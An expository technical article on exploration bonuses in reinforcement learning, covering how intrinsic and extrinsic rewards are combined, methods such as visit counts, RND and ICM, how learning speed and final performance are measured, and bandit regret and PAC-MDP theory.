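# Intrinsic and extrinsic reward in reinforcement learning: learning speed against final task performance

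## Task reward, exploration bonuses and why they are added together

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical score called the reward. The designer of a task chooses a reward whose total is high when the agent performs well, such as points in a video game or a 1 whenever a robot arm reaches an object. Many agents also receive a second reward that isn't tied to any particular task. The agent's own algorithm computes this reward, which rises when the agent meets something unfamiliar or hard to predict, or when its behaviour is varied. Researchers add it because an agent that never comes across the task reward has nothing to learn from. The drawback is that the agent then trains on the sum of both rewards, although its designer cares only about the task reward.

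### A small decision problem

For example, an agent might have to cross a building of 20 rooms in a row. Each room except the last has a red door and a blue door. One door leads to the next room and the other leads back to room 1, and the right colour varies from room to room. Entering room 20 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Taking a wrong door gives a reward of 0.001.

The room in which the agent stands is the state, and the door it takes is the action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state: "always red" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every door. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted return,

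$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an agent that takes the right door every time collects its 1 on the nineteenth step, for a return of 0.99¹⁸, or about 0.83. An agent that takes the wrong door in room 1 for ever collects coins worth 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which here means walking straight to room 20.

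A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent normally starts without knowing the transitions or the rewards and has to learn both by acting.

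If the agent tosses a coin at every door, it has a 1 in 524,288 chance of choosing 19 right doors in a row, and the average wait is about a million steps. Each extra room doubles the wait. The n-chain is a similar textbook example. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) note in *VIME* that the training time needed on it grows exponentially with the number of states under Boltzmann exploration, a common strategy that chooses actions at random but favours those that look better so far. Random search works when rewards are dense but breaks down when they are rare, as they are in some well-known test problems. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that rewards in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* lie hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

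The coins make the problem harder, because an agent that has found them must choose between collecting them (exploitation) and giving them up to try doors whose outcome it does not know (exploration). It can explore too little and settle for 0.1 without learning that 0.83 was available, or explore too much and keep giving up coins for information it no longer needs. This is the exploration-exploitation dilemma. Amin and colleagues separate undirected exploration, which relies on chance alone, from directed exploration, which uses what the agent has already seen to decide where to look next. The simplest undirected method is a random walk, like the coin toss at every door. Another common one is ε-greedy, which takes the action that looks best except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it chooses at random. Most exploration bonuses make exploration directed.

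### Two rewards and their sum

Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, define extrinsic reward as the output of a problem-specific reward function. Intrinsic reward comes from a function designed to help learning across a wide class of problems. In the building, the coins and the final 1 are extrinsic. A reward for entering a rarely visited room is intrinsic, since it would work equally well in another building. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, argue that reward signals lie on a continuum between the two. As a rough test for a trained agent, though, a reward is usually extrinsic if the designer would count it when grading the agent, and intrinsic if not.

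Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" to mean doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and "extrinsic motivation" to mean doing it for an external payoff such as a prize or a grade, as Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Machine-learning researchers borrow the contrast without relying on the psychology. Their intrinsic reward is a number computed from a visit counter or a network's error, and it doesn't show whether the agent enjoys anything. Barto and Şimşek distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward by purpose rather than by location, because an animal's brain generates all of its reward signals, even those triggered by food.

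The agent then trains on the mixed reward,

$$r = r_E + \lambda\, r_I,$$

where $r_E$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_I$ the intrinsic reward and λ the bonus weight. Papers disagree on the letter. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write β, while Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write η and allow it to shrink over time.

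Exploration bonuses are added to the task reward, rather than handled by a separate mechanism, mostly because any algorithm that can maximise one reward can maximise the sum without modification. Addition also helps the agent reach distant rooms. Since the return adds up future rewards, a bonus in room 12 raises the value of the right doors in rooms 1 to 11, and the agent learns a route to the unfamiliar room instead of jittering near the start. Caron and colleagues interpret the sum more formally as the regularised version of a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises task return subject to a minimum total of exploration and λ is the multiplier on that constraint.

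Adding the two rewards also lets an algorithm estimate their returns separately and discount them at different rates, because the return on the mixed reward is the task return plus λ times the bonus return. Burda and colleagues do this, and let the bonus return continue past "game over" while the task return stops there. They reason that dying should not erase the value of novelty the agent could still find in its next attempt. If the task return also continued, an agent could exploit it by repeatedly collecting an early reward and then dying on purpose.

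Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early exploration bonus in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). His method trains a model to predict the environment and rewards the controller where the prediction fails. As the model improves, the reward shrinks, and the controller "gets bored" and moves on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that the controller gets stuck where outcomes are random, because the predictions never improve and the reward continues. He therefore rewarded the change in the model's reliability instead of its error, and added this bonus to the external reward.

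Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the term "intrinsic motivation" from psychology. Their agent moves about a simulated playroom in which certain events, such as a light going on or a bell ringing, count as salient. When a salient event occurs, the agent receives an intrinsic reward proportional to one minus the probability its learned model gave that event. The aim was for agents to build up a stock of reusable skills, much as children do at play, and not only to find one task's reward sooner.

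### The main bonuses

**Visit counts.** The oldest family pays for going where the agent has seldom been:

$$r_I = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

with N(s) the number of visits to state s so far. The first visit to a room pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1. Many versions count pairs of state and action instead. The square root has a statistical origin, since uncertainty about an average shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate, and it underlies the formal guarantees that exist for bonuses of this kind in small problems.

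**Pseudo-counts.** Raw counts are useless when the state is a screen image, because almost no image ever occurs twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, get round this with a density model, which assigns every state a probability on the basis of the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of state s before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model behaved like a table of N̂ visits out of n̂, then ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations gives

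$$\hat N(s) = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho},$$

and N̂ takes the place of N in the bonus. If one more look at an image lifts its probability only from 0.100 to 0.109, the agent has in effect seen it about ten times. A large jump means that the image is new.

**Prediction error (ICM).** The intrinsic curiosity module, from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, is closest to Schmidhuber's first proposal:

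$$r_I = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here φ(s) is a learned summary of the state, φ̂ is the agent's prediction of that summary from its previous state and action, and η is a scaling constant. The bonus is larger where the agent cannot yet predict the consequences of its actions. A second network is trained to predict which action the agent took from φ before and after a step, and φ learns to represent only what helps with that prediction. Leaves moving in the wind do not help, so φ should leave them out, and the agent should not keep watching them for the bonus.

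**Random network distillation (RND).** Burda and colleagues drop the forecasting of consequences altogether. They fix a network f with random weights and train a second network f̂ to copy its output on the states the agent visits:

$$r_I = \big\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \big\rVert^2.$$

The copy is accurate on familiar states and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The output of f has no meaning, but it is fixed for each input, which removes the error that comes from trying to predict chance events. In the standard "noisy TV" example, an agent rewarded for failed predictions can sit forever in front of a screen of static. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed output with samples from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

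**Information gain.** Suppose the agent holds a probability distribution p(θ) over the possible rules θ of its environment. Houthooft and colleagues reward it for changing its mind:

$$r_I = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid \text{history and new observation})\;\big\Vert\;p(\theta \mid \text{history})\,\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the updated beliefs have moved from the old ones. Static on a screen is unpredictable, but once the agent knows it is static, seeing more of it doesn't change the agent's beliefs and so gives no bonus. The exact update is intractable for large models, so practical versions approximate it. Information gain is also related to counting. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of density models, the information gained about the model from seeing a state is at most 1/N̂.

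**Policy entropy.** This bonus looks at the agent's behaviour and not at what it has seen:

$$r_I = \mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its options open. At a door in the building, choosing by coin toss gives an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, while always making the same choice gives 0. The weight on this term is usually called the temperature and written α, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The best-known algorithm that uses the term is *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), whose objective becomes the ordinary one as α goes to 0. Unlike a visit-count bonus, an entropy bonus does not automatically shrink with experience. If α is fixed, a coin toss receives the same bonus on the millionth visit as on the first.

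**Bonuses that reset each episode.** An episode is one attempt, from start to finish. In many newer test environments each episode has a fresh layout, so it makes sense to ask what is new within this attempt as well as over the agent's lifetime. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, known as E3B, use

$$r_I = x_t^{\top} C^{-1} x_t, \qquad C = \kappa I + \sum_{i<t} x_i x_i^{\top},$$

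where $x_t = \phi(s_t)$ is a learned summary of the state at step t, like ICM's, the sum runs over the earlier steps of the same episode, and κ is a small constant that keeps the matrix C invertible. The bonus is large when the current state points in a direction that the episode's earlier states have hardly covered. If φ merely labels each state separately, C is a table of visits and the bonus comes down to roughly one over the number of visits in this episode.

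NovelD, which *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) sets out clearly, combines the two time scales:

$$r_I = \max\big(\nu(s_{t+1}) - c\,\nu(s_t),\,0\big)\cdot \mathbb 1\big[N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1\big].$$

The novelty ν is measured over the agent's lifetime, typically as the RND error, c is a constant, and the last factor is 1 on the first visit to a state in an episode and 0 afterwards. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. *BeBold* (2020) describes this as exploring beyond the boundary of the explored region. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) targets the same boundary by rewarding states where a few actions are expected to lead to far more novelty than the rest.

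### Sooner, but perhaps not better

A count bonus rewards the agent in the building for going on to room 7, then room 8, so it may well reach room 20 in far fewer than a million steps. The bonus is then no longer needed, but it is still part of what the agent trains to maximise, and the best policy for the mixed reward may not be the best policy for the task. Barto and Şimşek noted early on that intrinsic reward in effect redefines the problem, and that an agent may pursue it at the expense of the extrinsic goal. Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that does not fade may bias the trained policy away from the optimum. An agent trained with the bonus may therefore find the first task reward much sooner but end up doing the task worse than an agent trained without it, provided the second agent had time to find the reward at all.

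Because of that proviso, we need to distinguish asymptotic performance from final performance. Let $J_E(\pi_k)$ be the expected task return, excluding the bonus, of the policy after k steps of training. Asymptotic performance is the level that $J_E(\pi_k)$ approaches as k grows without limit. Final performance is $J_E(\pi_K)$, where K is the step at which the experimenter stopped training. Suppose that in the building an agent with a bonus climbs quickly and levels off at 0.7, while an agent without one stays at 0.1 for a million steps and then climbs to 0.83. Judged by final performance, the bonus appears to help a lot if training stops at half a million steps, but to hurt if it stops at three million.

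Training time is limited, so researchers use final performance to estimate asymptotic performance, and the quality of that estimate depends on the training budget. Ali Taïga and colleagues stop every agent at 200 million frames of game play, whereas most of the runs by Burda and colleagues continue to 1.97 billion. A low score at the end of a run can therefore mean either that the bonus has reduced the best performance the agent can reach or that the agent was still improving.

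## How learning speed and final performance are measured

Most measures of an agent's training summarize its learning curve, which plots the agent's average task return, h(t), against the number of training steps, t.

Two hypothetical agents show how much a comparison depends on the way learning curves are summarized. Agent A trains on task reward alone. It scores 0 until 4 million steps, rises linearly to 1.0 by 6 million and stays there. Agent B also receives a bonus. It rises linearly to 0.8 by 2 million steps and does not improve further.

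| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach 0.5 | 5 million | 1.25 million | B |
| Steps to reach 0.9 | 5.8 million | never | A |
| Area under the curve at 10 million steps | 5.0 | 7.2 | B |
| Area under the curve at 30 million steps | 25.0 | 23.2 | A |
| Final score at 5 million steps | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Final score at 10 million steps | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

After t million steps, for t of at least 6, the area under A's curve is t − 5 and the area under B's is 0.8t − 0.8, so the areas are equal at 21 million steps. The scores cross at 5.6 million. Between those points A has the higher score and B has the larger area, so an experimenter who stops there can name either agent the winner by choosing the measure. Even if the measure is fixed in advance, the winner depends on the number of training steps.

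### Speed

The most direct measure of speed is the time to threshold. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) gives it as

$$\min\{\,t \mid h(t) \ge \tau\,\},$$

the first step at which the curve reaches a chosen level τ. The table shows the weakness: B is four times as fast as A at τ = 0.5 and never arrives at τ = 0.9. A run that never arrives has no time to average, and leaving such runs out flatters an unreliable method. The measure also ignores everything after the crossing, and on a noisy curve the first crossing may be a lucky evaluation.

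The choice of horizontal axis can change which agent appears to learn faster. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend counting steps instead of episodes when the aim is to measure reward earned during learning. In their example, one agent spends 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring thoroughly, while another reaches the goal by chance in 100. By the second episode the explorer may be nearly optimal, so a plot by episode makes it look much the faster learner, although it has used about a hundred times as much experience. Comparisons can also mislead when an agent explores for a while before it trains on the task. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes comparisons that ignore such earlier training, treating it as a sunk cost, from those that include it by shifting the learning curve to the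 right. Only the second kind fairly tests whether exploration reduces the total experience needed.

The area under the curve, $\int_0^T h(t)\,dt$, covers all of training up to the budget T. Dividing it by T gives the average height of the curve, which Patterson and colleagues call the return rate. In *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015) introduced a version called AUC-100 for testing exploration bonuses on Atari games. It divides the area under the game-score curve by 100 times the best score from earlier work, so a value of 1 corresponds to 100 epochs of play at that level. Their runs were shorter than those in the earlier work, but they did not consider this a flaw because they cared mainly about the rate of learning. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a bonus that lowered the best performance an agent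 could eventually reach could still do very well on AUC-100.

The area under the learning curve can also be high for an agent that learns quickly but whose performance then collapses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a simple learner with hand-designed image features that reaches a high score in the game *Centipede* early in training and then loses it. The area under its curve is still well above that of DQN, a deep-network agent with lower but steadier scores.

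### The end of the curve

In the original Atari protocol, from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), an agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more with learning switched off. The score was the average over those 500 episodes, and the experimenters repeated the whole trial 30 times. This protocol measures final performance well but does not measure learning speed.

Many later experimenters evaluated the agent at intervals and reported the best result. This hides any later collapse and inflates the score, because the highest of several noisy numbers tends to be a lucky one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) give the example of CURL, a method whose reported score was the maximum over ten evaluations. When they scored CURL's own baseline the same way, the baseline scored far higher than CURL.

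Averaging over the end of training avoids this. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends the mean score of the last k episodes. It uses the last 100 episodes before each of 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, to show some of the curve's shape. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, take the mean over the final 20% of checkpoints. But if performance is still rising, the average is lower than the final score. If training stopped at 6 million steps, agent A would finish at 1.0, but its mean over the last 20% of training would be 0.7, below B's 0.8. A flat curve is better evidence of asymptotic performance than a high one, but even a flat curve can start to climb later, as A's does at 4 million steps.

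### Many tasks at once

Scores from different games have no common scale, so a comparison across tasks needs some way of combining them. One is to ask how often one method beats another. Agarwal and colleagues pair every run of method X on a task with every run of method Y. With N runs of X and K of Y there are NK pairs. If X scores higher in w of them and ties in d, its probability of beating Y on that task is

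$$\frac{w + d/2}{NK},$$

and the average over all tasks is the probability of improvement. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, used it to compare agents with and without an RND bonus on Atari games, and got 0.49.

A probability of improvement near 0.5 could mean that the bonus has no effect, or that it has large effects in both directions. Suppose a bonus raises the score of every run on five games from 0 to 1, and lowers the score of every run on five others from 1.00 to 0.99. The probability of improvement is exactly 0.5, although most designers would gladly accept that trade. Agarwal and colleagues note that the measure ignores the size of the change, and recommend reporting it alongside others.

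Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. This keeps one extreme score from dominating the result, as it can with an ordinary mean. The drawback for exploration bonuses is that the tasks where a bonus matters most are often the few on which agents score close to zero, and those runs may fall in the discarded bottom quarter. It therefore helps to also report results by task and the mean of the bottom quarter, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest for tracking progress on the hardest tasks.

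### Distance between final behaviours

Two agents can earn the same score in different ways. To measure how far a bonus changes what an agent finally does, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, let trained agents walk around small grid maps for N = 5,000 steps and count the visits to each square. Their policy divergence is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big|S_{(i,j)} - S'_{(i,j)}\big|,$$

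where S is the number of visits to square (i, j) by the agent trained with a bonus and S′ the number by the agent trained without one. It runs from 0, when the two spend their time in the same places, to 2, when they share no square at all. The published figures average it over ten layouts of each map.

A large divergence isn't necessarily bad. Two equally short routes to a goal can have almost no squares in common, and the no-bonus agent may be the one taking the poor route, as Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found on some maps. The measure also ignores the order of the visits. On one map the experimenters chose a weight of only 0.000001 for an entropy bonus, yet the divergence was 0.99, so some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs. Computing the divergence between two sets of no-bonus runs would show how much.

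### Cumulative and simple regret

The tension between area and final score has an exact counterpart in the multi-armed bandit, about the simplest problem in which exploration has a price. A bandit has K actions, called arms, and no states to move between. Arm i pays a random reward with mean $\mu_i$, and $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm. A learner pulls arms $I_1, \dots, I_n$ over n rounds and then recommends one arm, $J_n$. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study the relation between two quantities:

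$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}), \qquad r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}.$$

The cumulative regret $R_n$ is the reward given up while learning. The simple regret $r_n$ is the reward given up each time someone follows the recommendation made after learning. If the best possible score is 1.0 and the learning curves show what the agents earned during training, these regrets can be calculated for A and B. After 10 million steps, A has a cumulative regret of 5.0 and a simple regret of 0, while B has a cumulative regret of 2.8 and a simple regret of 0.2.

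Whether learning speed or final performance matters more depends on the consequences of mistakes made during learning. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where each poor choice of treatment affects a patient, with a company testing face creams before launch. The company cares about the cream it ends up selling, and testing a poor formula in the laboratory does it little harm.

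Their theorem shows that no learner can be ideal for both purposes. Suppose a learner guarantees that $\mathbb E R_n \le C\,\varepsilon(n)$ on every bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1, where ε is some function of n and C may depend on the bandit. Take any three or more such arms whose means all differ and are all below 1. Then there is a constant D, and an order in which to present the arms, such that

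$$\mathbb E r_n \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

with Δ the gap between the best arm and the second best. The lower the guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher this floor under the simple regret. (The clause about order rules out learners that always pull, say, the first arm and happen to be right.)

The proof rests on bad luck. The best arm pays nothing on its first T pulls with probability $(1-\mu^*)^T$. A learner that keeps its cumulative regret low can't afford many more pulls of an arm that looks so poor, so T stays small and the mistake stays fairly likely. Good learners for cumulative regret, such as UCB, which pulls the arm with the highest plausible mean, achieve ε(n) = ln n. Their simple regret can then fall no faster than a power of n. Pulling the arms in strict rotation and recommending the one with the highest average does better in the long run, because its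 simple regret falls exponentially:

$$\mathbb E r_n \le \sum_{i} \Delta_i \exp(-m\,\Delta_i^2).$$

Here m is the number of times the learner has pulled each arm, and $\Delta_i$ is how far the mean of arm i falls below the highest mean.

With three arms whose mean rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, rotating through them for 3,000 rounds gives up 300 in expected reward. The bound on the simple regret is then less than 0.000005. If the learner instead recommended each arm with the frequency with which it had pulled it, its expected simple regret would be $R_n/n$, or 0.1, from the same data. Exploration that lowers reward during learning can therefore improve the policy recommended afterwards, as long as the recommendation doesn't copy the exploration. An agent trained on a mixed reward uses a single policy both to explore and to perform the final task, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that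 policy. One way to separate the two roles again is to train a policy for each.

Bubeck and colleagues say that rotation's advantage holds only at large n. In their simulations, UCB gave better recommendations at moderate n, especially with many arms, because rotation uses most of its pulls on arms that are plainly bad. Some other exploration strategies use what they have observed without trying to maximize reward. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one called Successive Rejects, which works in K − 1 phases and whose simple regret also falls exponentially.

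The conflict also arises in problems with states. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives an example with a starting state and two actions. The better action leads to state 2 with a small probability p and otherwise to state 1, while the worse action always leads to state 2. A learner with low regret mostly takes the better action, so it sees state 2 in only about a fraction p of its episodes. If $\Delta_2$ is the gap in value between the actions available in state 2, this learner needs on the order of $1/(p\,\Delta_2^2)$ episodes to learn the right action there. A learner that deliberately takes the worse action needs about $1/\Delta_2^2$, a hundred times fewer when p is 0.01. Learning the right action in state 2 adds little to average return here, because a good policy seldom visits that state. It would matter much more if the trained agent later had to start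 there.

### Keeping the comparison fair

An experimenter can score the agent as it explores or score a separate evaluation policy. Suppose an agent in the 20-room building knows every right door but picks at random on 5% of its steps. Its return averages about 0.79 during training, against 0.83 with the random choices switched off. The training score makes the learned policy look worse than it is, because the agent is still exploring. Malegaonkar and colleagues avoid this by scoring a deterministic version of the policy. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* objects to relying on a separate evaluation phase, because an agent could then play badly throughout training and still score well. Reporting both scores meets this objection and shows how much return the agent loses to random choices. Switching off those choices doesn't remove a preference for novel rooms that the bonus has trained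 into the policy, so any remaining loss needs another explanation.

The bonus weight λ needs to be chosen just as carefully. Chen and colleagues chose one value for all their Atari games, which tests what a designer could expect on a new task. They also searched for the best value on each of a smaller set of games. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned λ by hand for each map and method, over a range from 1 down to 0.000001, which comes closer to testing the best a bonus can do. Tuning by task can hide a trade-off, because the search can set λ close to zero wherever the bonus does harm. It can also create an apparent benefit where there is none. Agarwal and colleagues examined a method whose reported scores were the best of eight settings on each game, with three runs per setting. When they repeated the selection on its baseline with a dummy setting that had no effect, much of the method's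 reported improvement appeared there too. The remedy is to give the no-bonus agent an equally large search over its own settings, and to score the selected settings on new runs. *The Arcade Learning Environment* went further, tuning on five games and testing on others.

Agarwal and colleagues report that studies usually use 3 to 10 runs per task, but on a benchmark of 26 Atari games with short training, they found that median scores needed 50 to 100 runs before the uncertainty was acceptable. When they compared an algorithm with itself, a difference of 20% could still appear with 100 runs on each side. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median. They recommend reporting bootstrap confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs, instead of an average alone.

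Sparse rewards make results from a small number of runs less reliable, since a run often either finds the reward or never does. On one map, the no-bonus agent of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues failed in two runs out of ten and averaged about 0.78, where successful agents reached about 0.95. Most runs learned a good policy, but the average alone suggests a mediocre one. If a fifth of all runs fail, an experimenter with five seeds has about a one in three chance of seeing no failures. The share of runs that found the reward is therefore worth reporting separately from the scores of those runs.

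A task can't show whether a bonus lowers final performance if the agent without the bonus never finds the reward, because that agent's score stays at zero and the bonus can only help. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues observe that researchers often test bonuses on such tasks, which leaves no baseline behaviour to compare with. They included maps that an agent can learn without a bonus, among them an 8-by-8 version of a locked-door puzzle that their no-bonus agent could not solve at 16 by 16. A known optimum, like the 0.83 in the building, can also serve as the reference. Without a known optimum or a baseline agent that learns the task, a higher score with the bonus shows that the agent found the reward, but not how much better an agent without the bonus might have done had it found the reward too.

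## The view that bonuses find reward sooner and then fade

On the most favourable view of exploration bonuses, the agent explores only early in training and afterwards behaves as if the bonus had never existed. Suppose an agent in the 20-room building remembers which doors it has tried and where they led. Even if it tries every wrong door once, those attempts take 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 steps, and the walk to room 20 takes another 19, compared with about a million steps for the coin-tosser. After those 209 steps the agent has nothing left to find out, so a bonus that measured its ignorance exactly would be zero and only the task reward would remain.

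The argument holds only if the bonus leads the agent to the reward quickly and then shrinks until it no longer changes what the agent does. For small problems, there are theorems about both conditions.

### Optimism under uncertainty

The theorems rest on a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which Amin and colleagues describe as preferring actions whose values are uncertain. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain it with a bandit. Before each pull, the learner does the following:

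1. It computes the average payoff so far of each arm i, written $\hat\mu_i$.
2. It computes a margin $\varepsilon_i$ such that the arm's true mean very probably lies between $\hat\mu_i - \varepsilon_i$ and $\hat\mu_i + \varepsilon_i$.
3. It pulls the arm with the highest upper end, $\hat\mu_i + \varepsilon_i$.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard margin after n pulls is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, an arm that has averaged 0.60 over 100 pulls has a margin of about 0.14, so the learner treats it as paying 0.74. After 400 pulls, the margin is about 0.07. This margin is an exploration bonus that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pulls.

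Suppose every interval contains its arm's true mean. Then the upper end of the chosen arm's interval is at least as high as the best arm's true mean, because otherwise the learner would have pulled the best arm. If the chosen arm's interval is narrow, its mean must be close to the best. If the interval is wide, the pull may turn out badly, but it narrows the interval, so the learner can make only a limited number of such pulls.

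Optimism also works because a learner that overestimates an arm pulls it, and the resulting data corrects the estimate. A learner that relies only on average rewards can abandon the best arm after a few unlucky pulls, and it then collects no data that would correct the underestimate.

### MBIE-EB: a bonus of β/√n

Strehl and Littman extend the idea to problems with states, in an algorithm called MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus). The agent keeps a table of the average reward R̂(s, a) and the observed frequencies T̂(s′|s, a) of each next state. It then solves

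$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where n(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s and β plays the part of the bonus weight λ. Q̃(s, a) is the agent's optimistic estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. When new data change the table, it solves the equations again, so its behaviour always reflects the current size of the bonus.

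If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Strehl and Littman set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln\frac{2|S||A|m}{\delta}},$$

with |S| states, |A| actions and a cap m on the number of tries of each pair that the agent uses as data. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, Q̃ never falls below the true optimal value. The logarithm allows for the many occasions on which some estimate might be unlucky.

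The guarantee that follows is known as PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal from the state it is in, on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

The proof divides state-action pairs into known ones, which the agent has tried m times, and unknown ones. The agent can't indefinitely keep having a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown pair, since there are only |S||A| pairs and each becomes known after m tries. When it doesn't have a fair chance, its model is accurate wherever its plan is likely to take it. Optimism also makes the plan look at least as good as the optimal one, so the plan's real value must be nearly optimal.

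In this proof the bonus stops falling at β/√m and never reaches zero. The agent can still be nearly optimal because m is large enough that collecting the remaining bonus forever is worth less than about a quarter of ε.

For the building, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁷ steps, far more than the coin-tosser's million. But it grows more slowly as rooms are added. Doubling the number of rooms multiplies it by four, whereas each extra room doubles the coin-tosser's wait. The formula is also an upper limit that may be very loose. The best lower bound that Strehl and Littman could cite, $|S||A|/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$, gives 40,000 steps. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) later proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

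The bonus that theory prescribes is usually too large in practice. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. Researchers who test them therefore tend to tune the constants by hand, after which the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

### BEB: a bonus of β/(1+n)

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, reduce the exploration by letting the bonus shrink faster. Their algorithm, BEB (Bayesian exploration bonus), uses

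$$\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)},$$

where n also includes any imaginary observations that express the agent's initial beliefs.

BEB is designed to approximate a different standard, the optimal Bayesian policy. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the possible rules of its environment and updates them as it observes. The optimal policy earns the most expected reward over the next H steps given those beliefs, taking into account what the agent will learn on the way. Computing it is infeasible in all but the simplest problems. Kolter and Ng prove that BEB with β = 2H² comes within ε of it on all but about $|S||A|H^6/\varepsilon^2$ steps, again leaving out constants and logarithms. This bound is smaller than the one for PAC-MDP methods because the agent doesn't have to learn the true rules of its environment. It can stop exploring once further exploration would lose more reward than it gains within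 H steps.

That agent may never find the best policy. Kolter and Ng prove that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus is at most $\beta/n^p$ for some p above 1/2. For any such bonus, there is a problem in which the agent has a probability above 0.15 of falling short of optimal by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps.

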